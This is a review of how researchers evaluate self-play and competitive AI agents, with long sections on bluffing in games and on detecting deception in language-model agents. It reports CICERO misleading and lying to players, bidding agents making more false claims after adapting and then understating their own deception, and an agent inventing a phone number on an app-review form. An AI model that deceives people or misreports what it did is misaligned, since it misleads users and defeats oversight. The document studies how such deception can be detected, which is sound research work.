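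An agent earns a point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied, so an easy game offers far more points than a hard one. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the scores and compared agents at several percentiles of the results. Suppose one agent scores 1.0 on 70% of the games and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.6 on all of them. The first has the higher average (0.7), but its 20th-percentile score is 0, compared with 0.6 for the second. Low percentiles therefore show when an agent fails completely on many games. Stooke and colleagues redefined the scale with each new generation of agents.

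The final agent earned some reward on every test level that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This breadth is impressive, but the test requires little skill, since one successful time step out of 900 earns a reward. When Stooke and colleagues trained the agent further on a new task for about 30 minutes, its performance often rose sharply, whereas agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

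That is much better transfer than Baker and colleagues saw. They had suggested that more varied environments might produce more reusable skills, and the XLand results fit that prediction. But the XLand agent also received a description of its goal as input, so researchers could ask for new behaviour without resetting any of the network. The results may be better as much because the skills were easier to elicit as because of the skills themselves.

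An XLand score records how long a goal was satisfied but not how the agent satisfied it. Something like box surfing would show up only as a higher score. Stooke and colleagues learned about the agent's methods by analysing its behaviour and writing tasks to probe it. They found, for example, that it tried things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal, and that it attacked players holding an object it needed, whatever those players intended.

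The successor study, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), tested its agents on 1,000 games that did not appear in training and summarised the results by the 20th-percentile score. These games came from the same distribution as the training games, so they were new combinations of familiar elements.

### Language models trained by self-play

Much of the recent work that researchers call self-play is not competitive. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, sort self-play into three types: single models that write and grade their own tasks, pairs of models with different roles, and larger groups of models that play games or divide up work. The second and third types include both competition and cooperation.

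SPIRAL is truly competitive because its games are zero-sum. Like SPIRAL, *Stratagem* (2026) uses zero-sum games to teach reasoning that carries over to other tasks. By contrast, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev et al., 2026) trained one model to write short computer programs and another to predict their output. It rewarded the first model for programs that extended what the second had recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would have failed, because a program can make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes.

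The evidence for SPIRAL's self-play training comes mainly from eight fixed benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. The average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved only from 23.9% to 25.9%. Competition does not account for all of Qwen3-4B's improvement. When Liu and colleagues instead trained it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, its average score rose to 39.7%, a gain more than half as large as the one from self-play.

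A benchmark average can hide a large change in behaviour. One side in a SPIRAL game may have an advantage, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe, so during training Liu and colleagues judged each result against the running average for that game and role. When they left out this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to nearly none, but its average on the reasoning benchmarks fell only from 44% to 40%.

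Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, and recognised regularities in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. These results support the claim that some habits carry over from games to mathematics, but the search could not detect any patterns beyond these three.

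Cowsik and colleagues measured how well their second model predicted text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its error fell predictably as compute increased. This is a cleaner test than most because the training data could not contain the answers, although they used text and DNA to choose some of the training settings. They also noticed that the first model had discovered mathematical sequences that people can recognise only because they already know them.

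Researchers have looked more extensively for unwanted changes in self-training without opponents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after training on self-generated data and found that safety declined in all of them. An agent that generated its own curriculum also became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. Nobody had intended these changes, but the researchers could detect them because safety tests already existed.

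Yu and colleagues criticise self-play research for relying on benchmarks as its main evidence and for concentrating on fields where a program can check the answers. They warn that the tasks a model sets itself may become narrower without immediately affecting benchmark scores. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, propose that automated evaluators monitor such systems continuously, because fixed benchmarks quickly become outdated and human evaluation is too slow.

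Automated evaluators can be misled by an answer's length, formatting or tone. Yu and colleagues tested several models as judges on 150 examples where this could happen. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 36% of the time. Both reached 75% when given written criteria, but such criteria, like test questions, cover only what their authors thought of.

### Open-world evaluations

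*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) proposes giving AI agents a few long, realistic tasks and studying the records of what they do. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The proposal concerns AI agents in general, however they were trained.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate an AI system's capabilities. Developers can train on any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, so a high score may not carry over to real work. An agent may also score low only because it got stuck on a badly designed button or had too small a budget.

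For their first test, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. They also found in the records that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and that it had found a cheaper way of working without being asked. Checking only whether the app was published would have missed both.

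Reading records or watching games can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to score. The OpenAI team discovered box surfing in roughly this way. Reviewers may still overlook such behaviour, though. Kapoor and colleagues note that the records of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that even an automated search may not find everything important.

The main objection is that such tests are expensive and hard to repeat. An experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. Websites change, and an agent may later find a published solution online. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so the tests cannot rank agents reliably. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can still pass once. But it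 does prove that success is possible. Kapoor and colleagues most want to know this because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They recommend recording every intervention, reporting costs and publishing the records so that others can check the conclusions.

### What fixed tests still do well

Fixed tests remain the better choice for measuring a known skill or comparing systems. If an agent solves half of 400 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That precision would be unaffordable if each task cost $1,000. Other researchers can repeat the test, and everyone can work towards the same target.

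A fixed test also gives developers a stable measure during training, when an agent's opponents and its win rate against them keep changing. Repeating the test at every checkpoint can show that the agent has lost a skill that no longer helps it win, as happened with object counting in hide-and-seek.

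## How can bluffs and feints be recognised in play?

A fixed test can easily miss bluffing, because a bluff can look exactly like an honest bet. In poker, whether a bet is a bluff depends on the bettor's hidden card, and how much it misleads an opponent depends on how the bettor plays when it holds other cards. Recognising bluffs therefore requires information that a spectator doesn't have.

### Why good play includes bluffing

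A program can learn to bluff without any concept of deception, because the best strategy in many games includes bluffing. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson trace the mathematical study of poker to work by Borel in 1938 and von Neumann in 1944.

In 1950, Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved the three-card game that served earlier as an example of exploitability. Each player starts with one chip in the pot, and a bet is one more chip. Kuhn found a family of equilibrium strategies for the first player, one for each value of a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets the jack with probability $a$ and the king with probability $3a$, and always checks with the queen. The jack and the king are equally likely, so the share of these bets that are bluffs is

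$$\frac{a}{a + 3a} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Suppose the second player holds the queen, which beats a jack and loses to a king. After a bet, the pot holds three chips, and calling costs one. If a quarter of the bets are bluffs, calling gains $\tfrac14 \times 3 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = 0$ chips on average compared with folding, so the two choices are equally good. If 40% of the bets were bluffs, calling every time would gain 0.6 chips per bet. If none were bluffs, the second player would fold every queen, and the first player would win nothing extra by betting with a king.

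The second player balances its calls in a similar way. It always calls with a king and calls with a queen a third of the time, so it folds one time in three when the first player bets with a jack. The bet wins one chip when the second player folds and loses two when it calls, for an average loss of one chip, the same as checking with the jack.

The first player can set $a$ to zero and never bluff, but the second player has to bluff to play perfectly. Its only equilibrium strategy is to bet the jack a third of the time when the first player checks.

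*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a more general rule. If the pot holds $K$ units and the bet is one unit, a player should make one bluff for every $K + 1$ bets with a winning hand, and the opponent should call with probability $K/(K+1)$. For a pot of two, the player should bluff once for every three bets with a winning hand, and the opponent should call two thirds of the time, as in Kuhn poker.

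Small rule changes can remove bluffing. Kuhn found that the first player should never bluff if the bet is larger than the ante, the chip each player puts in at the start. If the bet is twice the ante, neither player needs to bluff. A player who bets the jack then wins the two antes at most half the time, when the opponent folds a queen, and otherwise loses the same amount. Someone who can solve a game can therefore forecast which rule changes should remove bluffing.

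### Definitions that do not depend on intent

*Learning to Bluff* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2007) defines a bluff as an action that misrepresents a player's cards with the intent of making opponents drop out. Records of play don't show a neural network's intent, so a test for bluffing needs a definition based on what researchers can observe.

A bluff can be defined as an action that moves a well-informed opponent's estimate of the agent's hidden position away from the truth, and whose benefit depends on how the opponent responds. It can make the position look stronger, as when a player bets a jack, or weaker, as when a player checks with a king, which Kuhn calls underbidding. A feint works the same way but misleads the opponent about what the agent will do next.

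Some games make bluffs easy to count. Reddi and colleagues include the card game Bluff, also known as Cheat, in which players may lie about the cards they discard. A program can find every lie by comparing the claims with the cards. A bet in poker makes no explicit claim, so researchers have to work out what it implies from the way the agent usually plays. They can do this in three steps:

1. Compare how often the agent takes the action in different hidden states. The simulator records these states, and researchers can also change the hidden card and ask the network what it would do.
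2. Calculate what an opponent who knew these frequencies would believe after seeing the action. If $P(s)$ is the probability of hidden state $s$ beforehand and $\pi(x \mid s)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$ in that state, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s)\,\pi(x \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\pi(x \mid s')}.$$

3. Let the opponent see the hidden state, or stop it from responding, and find out whether the behaviour disappears. This usually requires further training, because the agent has no way of knowing that its card is now visible and will go on bluffing until it learns that bluffs fail.

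### The tests in Kuhn poker

Take a first player with $a = 0.2$, which bets the jack 20% of the time and the king 60%. An opponent with the queen initially gives each of the other two cards a probability of 50%. Its estimate then changes as follows:

| First player's card | How often it bets | Probability the opponent gives the true card after a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 20% | 25% | 67% |
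| King | 60% | 75% | 33% |

Betting the jack halves the probability that the opponent assigns to the true card. Checking with the king also misleads the opponent, while betting the king or checking with the jack brings its estimate closer to the truth. Researchers who could not query the policy would need a fair number of game records. With 300 hands in which the player held a jack, the 20% betting rate would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

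The third test concerns payoffs. The next table gives the first player's average winnings in chips against an equilibrium opponent, one that sees the first player's card, and one that must call every bet but otherwise plays as before.

| First player's action | Equilibrium opponent | Opponent sees the card | Opponent must call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet the jack | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Check with the jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
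| Bet the king | +1.17 | +1 | +2 |
| Check with the king | +1.17 | +1 | +1.17 |

In both altered games, betting the jack loses one more chip than checking, so further training should eliminate that bet. If the opponent can see the king, it folds to a bet, so the first player does equally well by betting or checking. If the opponent must call, betting the king becomes more profitable than before. Forcing the opponent to call therefore separates bluffs from strong bets more clearly than revealing the card does.

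### DeepNash and later Stratego programs

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board. When two pieces meet, both players learn what they are, and the lower-ranked piece is usually lost. One exception is the Spy, a very weak piece that captures the highest-ranked piece, the 10, if it attacks first.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, an online games platform. It does not explicitly model what its opponent believes, so it had to learn any bluffs from the results of its games.

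The paper illustrates three bluffs. In a "positive" bluff, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a hidden Scout, a piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent tried to capture the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. In a "negative" bluff, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost. In the third example, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy, which allowed it to capture a 5 with a 7 a few moves later. This resembles a feint, since the gain came from a piece other than the Scout.

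Perolat and colleagues identified these bluffs by interpreting the matches. They say they describe the behaviour as a human observer naturally might, using words such as "deception". One of them, Vincent de Boer, is a three-time world champion, so their reading of the opponents' moves is probably good. But they give no figures with the examples for how often DeepNash chases an 8 with a Scout or with the real 10. If it often chased with weak pieces, a well-informed opponent would have had little reason to expect the 10. Researchers could measure these frequencies by giving the network the same position with a different hidden piece.

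Hiding a piece's rank is also different from bluffing. In one match, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its hidden 9 but did not consider the move, probably because it would have revealed the 9. Holding back in this way keeps the opponent uncertain but does not necessarily mislead it.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, doubt that DeepNash's opponents were a demanding test. Most Stratego players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there. Those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a bluff that it would repeat.

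Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a harder test against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. He knew it would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to find its weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, lost one and drew four. Players observed, again from impressions rather than counts, that it uses some bluffs less often than people do and uses others that people consider too risky.

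Ataraxos has a belief network that could help researchers count bluffs. The network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from the information available to a player. Sokota and colleagues trained it on Ataraxos's games against itself, in which they knew the true pieces, and use it to choose better moves. Researchers could also apply it to Ataraxos's own pieces and look for moves after which the estimated probability of the true piece falls. That would make the second test practical in a game with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces. The estimates would be those of an opponent familiar with Ataraxos's habits, and a human opponent might draw different conclusions from the same move.

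### Feints

Observers have credited AlphaStar with feints in StarCraft II, where players can't see most of what happens away from their own units. It appeared to send troops in one direction while preparing an attack elsewhere. However, an army may also turn back because it met more defenders than expected, so a recording of a single match isn't always enough to tell a feint from a change of plan.

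Researchers could test this by restarting the game many times from just before the first advance, with and without it. If the advance was a feint, it should draw defenders away, and the later attack should succeed more often when they leave. The attack should also follow in games where the advancing troops discover nothing new.

A simpler case is the simulated penalty kicker that Bansal and colleagues trained, which darted left and right before reaching the ball. Researchers could train it further against a goalkeeper that cannot move. If the kicker stopped darting, it had probably been doing so because the goalkeeper reacted. If it continued, the darting might just be part of how it runs, but that conclusion would be less certain because training is unlikely to remove a habit that doesn't hurt performance.

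### Counting bluffs in Leduc poker

In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) counted bluffs using fixed criteria rather than only choosing examples. They used a version of Leduc poker with a full 52-card deck. Each player receives one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. A pair beats any single card.

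The study compared two learning methods. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from game theory, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts towards the better ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward from each action. The CFR and DQN agents trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

The first criterion counts a raise as a bluff if the player has no pair and its private card is below a 10. The second is close to the definition above. With $h$ for the player's hand, $s(h)$ for its strength and $u(h,x)$ for the average payoff of action $x$, a raise is a bluff if

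$$s(h) < \mathbb{E}[s(h') \mid \text{raise}] \quad \text{and} \quad u(h, \text{raise}) > u(h, \text{check or call}).$$

To count as a bluff, a raise must be made with a weaker hand than an observer would expect after seeing the raise, and it must earn more than the passive option. Calculating an observer's full beliefs would have taken too much computation, so Začiragić and colleagues instead used the average strength of the hands with which players had raised in similar situations.

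Both agents bluffed by both criteria, CFR more often than DQN. A bluff counted as successful if the opponent folded immediately. By the first criterion, 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's succeeded. By the second, 37% and 39% did.

The first criterion is too broad. Before the shared card appears, a 9 beats at least 28 of the 51 cards that the opponent could hold, so a player who raises with it may expect to have the better hand. By this criterion, CFR's bluffs were most common with cards from 7 to 9, and DQN's with 4s and 5s. Začiragić and colleagues conclude that the two agents bluff with hands of different strength. By the second criterion, however, CFR's bluffs were most common with cards from 5 to 7, and DQN's with 5s and 6s, so much of the difference may come from counting reasonable raises as bluffs.

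The second criterion can also miss real bluffs. In Kuhn poker, betting the jack against an equilibrium opponent earns the same as checking, so a rule that requires a bluff to earn more would reject every equilibrium bluff with that card. The comparison with an opponent that cannot respond avoids this problem because it tests where the payoff comes from, not whether it is higher.

The success rates reflect the opponent's behaviour more than the bluffer's. The opponent cannot see the private card, so it may fold about as often when the same raise is made with a strong card. Začiragić and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that both agents were comparably skilled, but two agents could fold equally often for different reasons. They also acknowledge that training had not converged, so the rates may not apply to fully trained agents. The study does show that two very different learning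 methods can both produce bets that fit a reasonable definition of a bluff.

### Accidents that look like bluffs

An agent that plays Kuhn poker at random bets half the time whether it holds the jack or the king, so its bets give no information about which of the two it has. After a bet, an opponent holding the queen estimates a 50% chance that the agent has the king, the same as before. A criterion based only on the card would still class the agent as a frequent bluffer, because it bets the jack more often than any equilibrium player does.

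Exploration can produce accidents that look more like bluffs. Many agents occasionally try random actions during training to discover better ones. Suppose an agent has learned to bet every king and check every jack, but acts at random 5% of the time. It bets the jack 2.5% of the time and the king 97.5%. When it bets the jack, the opponent's estimate of the chance that it holds a jack drops from 50% to 2.5%, a much larger shift than an equilibrium bluff causes. The bet may succeed, because the opponent has learned that bets nearly always mean a king. Turning exploration off would show that the agent has not learned to bluff.

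An AI system can make errors even when it isn't deliberately exploring. DeepNash's network gives every legal move at least a small probability, which led to occasional mistakes. Perolat and colleagues reduced these by training the network further and filtering out unlikely moves during play. Before these changes, an odd move with a weak piece could have been either a bluff or a mistake.

The bluff reported in *Learning to Bluff* may also have been a mistake by the agent. Hurwitz and Marwala trained four agents to play Lerpa, a card game in which players decide in turn whether to stay in, and dealt them the same hands repeatedly. One agent stayed in with weak cards, and another folded a very good hand. Eventually the first agent folded, and the second immediately started playing, which Hurwitz and Marwala take as proof that the bluff had worked. The second agent does seem to have reacted to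 the first. But the first agent folded because it kept losing to a third player, so staying in may have been a mistake it had not yet corrected.

It is hard to rule out accidents from selected examples of bluffs. If a program made 200 moves in each of 50 Stratego games, and one move in 1,000 happened to look like a bluff, there would be about ten examples to pick from. Measuring how often an agent bluffs requires a criterion fixed in advance and a count of all the positions in which it could have bluffed. The results should also include how often the agent takes the same action in strong positions.

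In Kuhn poker, researchers can compare an agent's play with the exact equilibrium. At equilibrium, the first player can bet the jack anywhere from never to a third of the time, so that rate alone is weak evidence of how well an agent bluffs. The ratio of king bets to jack bets is more informative, because an equilibrium player that ever bets the jack must bet the king three times as often.

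## Can deception be detected in language models that compete?

Deception in language is in one way easier to check than a bluff in poker, because a sentence such as "I will defend you" is an explicit claim. Researchers can compare it with the facts, what the speaker knew and what the speaker did next. But an agent can also mislead by being vague or leaving something out, which gives researchers no false statement to find.

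A false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, because the model may be wrong, or may make a promise and later change its plan. To distinguish these cases from deception, researchers need evidence of what the model knew or intended when it spoke. They have looked for it in transcripts, in private plans that models write before speaking, and in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

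### CICERO's promises

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private, where their promises are not binding, and then all move at the same time. In 2022, Meta's program CICERO played 40 games in an online league and scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how CICERO worked. A planner, trained partly by self-play, chose CICERO's moves for the turn and the moves to seek from its partner. A language model then wrote a message to match. This model had learned from about 40,000 human games, so CICERO's way of talking came from imitating people, while competition shaped its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues write that controlling the messages through the planner made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

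In tests by CICERO's developers, experts judged 93% of 126 unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan. In a separate test, a filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. CICERO could still make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later, because it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message.

Another filter removed messages that would make CICERO's intended move less valuable, such as one telling a rival where CICERO was about to attack. This systematically withheld information, though it did not make CICERO say anything false. Noam Brown, one of the developers, said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the team was filtering out "the most extreme forms of deception". Earlier versions were more deceptive and played poorly.

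*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examines the game transcripts and disputes Meta's claim. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to protect England there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. In another case, CICERO's server failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

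These examples show that CICERO misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, a definition that does not require intent. Their claim that CICERO planned its deception in advance is harder to establish. The planner considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, so the language model may have been imitating human players who plot. The girlfriend message had nothing to do with moves, so comparing it with the plan could not have shown that it was false.

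*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports how often CICERO and people broke commitments in 24 new games they played together. A program translated messages into moves and recorded a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move but did not make it. CICERO broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other.

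Only 51% of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It also could not detect false offers of an alliance that named no specific move. CICERO may well have broken its word less often than people did, but the comparison assumes that the program makes similar errors for both. A rate per message also counts a decisive betrayal the same as a trivial one.

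### Transcripts scored by a judge

Researchers often use a second language model to judge statements that do not mention a specific move. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Deception*, using a simulated market with 50 scenarios. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and delivery times. A client sees only their public statements and picks a winner. An auditor sees the profiles as well and counts false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

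Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a bidding session, each agent reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions. The model weights did not change, so the agents adapted in context rather than through competitive training. The table shows the range across the six models when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Measure | Before adapting | After adapting |
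|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with deceptive content | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents made false claims in most sessions even before they adapted, and adaptation made deception more frequent within each session. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace. The experiment does not test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once.

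It is also unclear how much the extra deception helped. When Ying and colleagues guided the agents towards honesty instead, Gemini won every bid. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi K2 in those sessions, compared with fewer than four under neutral adaptation. Either the guidance failed or the auditor counted some forceful but honest salesmanship as deception. Ying and colleagues report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judges. But GPT-4o was both client and auditor, so any blind spot would affect both which agents win bids and which are caught deceiving.

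Vague statements are harder to judge. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Most players are crewmates who try to finish their tasks, while one or more secret impostors try to kill them without being identified. After discussions, the players vote on whom to eject. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2 with fixed weights and adapted only by keeping notes within a game.

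Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types. It classed 91.2% as equivocation, vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. No type had a statistically reliable link with winning. Equivocation may still have helped, because impostors who were already under suspicion may have used it most.

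Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a random sample of 50 statements, whereas the two human coders agreed with each other on 73%. This agreement reasonably supports the result on equivocation. But at the reported rates, a sample of 50 would contain about one falsehood and probably no concealment, so it provides almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises either.

The low figure for concealment may also reflect how hard it is to detect. In one of the study's examples, an impostor says "I finished my tasks quickly" and leaves out a killing nearby. A judge can recognise this as concealment only by knowing about the killing. Similarly, a judge would need to know who the killer is to tell whether "I didn't really see what happened" is evasive, since a crewmate could say it honestly.

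### Private plans compared with public announcements

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by asking agents to state their plans privately before they speak. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in *When Agents Lie*. Agents played six games from economics in groups of five, with ten rounds per game. In each round, they privately wrote down their plans, announced their actions to the group and then chose what to do. The models' weights did not change, but after every round the agents rated how much they trusted each other, and they saw those ratings in the next round.

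An announcement was broken if the agent's action differed from it. If the private plan had also differed from the announcement, Shi and colleagues called the deception premeditated. When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of broken announcements varied greatly between games:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
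| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of those announcements were premeditated by this definition. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements there matched an earlier plan.

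Agents can break their announcements without harming anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do worse if everyone does. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 each per round. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each per round.

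Honest announcements do not guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, both at first promised to order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive meals. A measure based only on announcements would show deception disappearing, even though the agents were still ordering the expensive meals.

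Private plans are useful evidence because they come before the public statement. But Shi and colleagues warn that the plans, as text the model generates, may not reflect the computation behind its choices. The experiment also showed each agent its private plan again just before the final decision, which may have encouraged the agent to follow the plan and contributed to the high rate of premeditation.

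Agents' private statements may be least reliable when researchers most need them, after the agents have been guided towards deception. Ying and colleagues asked their agents whether they had deceived anyone and compared the answers with the auditor's. After neutral or honesty-guided adaptation, the agents acknowledged all their deception. After guidance towards deception, Gemini acknowledged 67% and Qwen3 Max 70%. Ying and colleagues call this rationalisation and self-deception. A simpler explanation is that the new instructions changed what the models counted as deceptive. Under either explanation, a monitor that relied on the models' own reports would miss about a third of these cases.

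### Internal activations

Activations might reveal deception even when a model's private statements do not. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) claims to use activations to separate lies from honest answers perfectly. The idea is that a model that knows the truth but says something else has to represent both, which makes its activations more complex.

The measure is called residual rank. At each layer, the activations form a table with one row per token. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks this table down into patterns and gives each a strength $\sigma_i$, from strongest to weakest. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that remains after the top eight:

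$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

If the strengths add up to 100 and the top eight account for 80, residual rank is 0.20. Nyoma averages it over the layers.

In the main tests, Nyoma asked three small models factual questions directly and then again with an instruction to role-play a story in which the true answer was wrong. The lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer for every fact tested (18, 40 and 34 in the three models). In another test, Nyoma told two of the models to make the user believe something false but let them invent the lie. Residual rank was again higher for every lie (24 and 11 facts). Telling the models to hide the deception did not make it harder to detect.

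The main reason for doubt is that the prompts told the models to lie, so the lying and honest prompts differed and the measure may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Nyoma partly addressed this by padding one model's honest prompts with a repeated filler word until they were as long as the lying prompts. The separation remained perfect on 20 facts. But repeating a word matches only the length of an instruction, not its variety, and residual rank measures variety. A better test would give the model the same instruction every time and compare its lies with its truthful answers.

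Nyoma also tried to separate lying from being wrong. One copy of GPT-2, a small older model, learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word. Another learned only the wrong answers. Residual rank was 0.165 for the first model's lies and 0.077 for the second model's errors. However, only the lying prompts contained the trigger word, and this extra word could explain much of the difference. The first model's honest answers, which had no trigger, scored 0.076, almost the same as the second model's errors. Extra tokens matter a lot in short prompts, because a prompt of eight tokens or fewer always has a residual rank of zero.

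The samples are also small. Even with no mistakes on 20 facts, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The perfect results on individual facts also come from comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question, which someone monitoring a real conversation usually doesn't have.

A separate detector, trained on activations from one model and one type of lying prompt, did worse on a different model and type of prompt, with an average AUC of 0.821. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Nyoma controlled for prompt length, the AUC for transfer from one model to another fell in one case from 0.96 to nearly zero, meaning the detector rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

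Nyoma acknowledges many of these problems and notes that no test covered deception arising from a model's own learned goals. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and none had learned through competition to deceive. *Rift* is therefore weak evidence that anyone could detect deception in a model trained to win.

### When most statements are honest

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1% of statements are deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of honest statements. Out of 10,000 statements, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

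$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the alarms to be correct. But if 90% of the cases were deceptive, as in the bidding sessions, more than 99% of the detector's alarms would be correct even with a 5% false-alarm rate. An experiment in which most agents deceive can therefore make a detector look much better than it would be in ordinary use.

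In the CICERO games, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to mark every lie they sent and every message they suspected. People sent each other 2,276 messages and marked 45 of them as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those (about 3%) were ones their senders had marked as lies. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The recipients flagged 11% of the lies and 7% of the other messages. Players also suspected CICERO's messages twice as often as those from people, although CICERO seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did.

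A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same accuracy and examined the 590 flagged statements, it would flag about 90 deceptive ones and 25 honest ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that both mistake vagueness for deception would share many false alarms, so combining different kinds of evidence, such as a transcript and a private plan, is better.

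A detector that is unreliable for single statements can still help estimate how often a model deceives. In the example, it flags 5.9% of statements, but would flag only 5% if all of them were honest. Each percentage point of deceptive statements adds 0.9 points to the alarm rate, so the estimate is that 1% of statements are deceptive. But if the false-alarm rate were 5.9%, an entirely honest model would produce the same number of alarms. Researchers therefore need to measure false alarms on honest statements from the same setting.

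### Does learned deception carry over?

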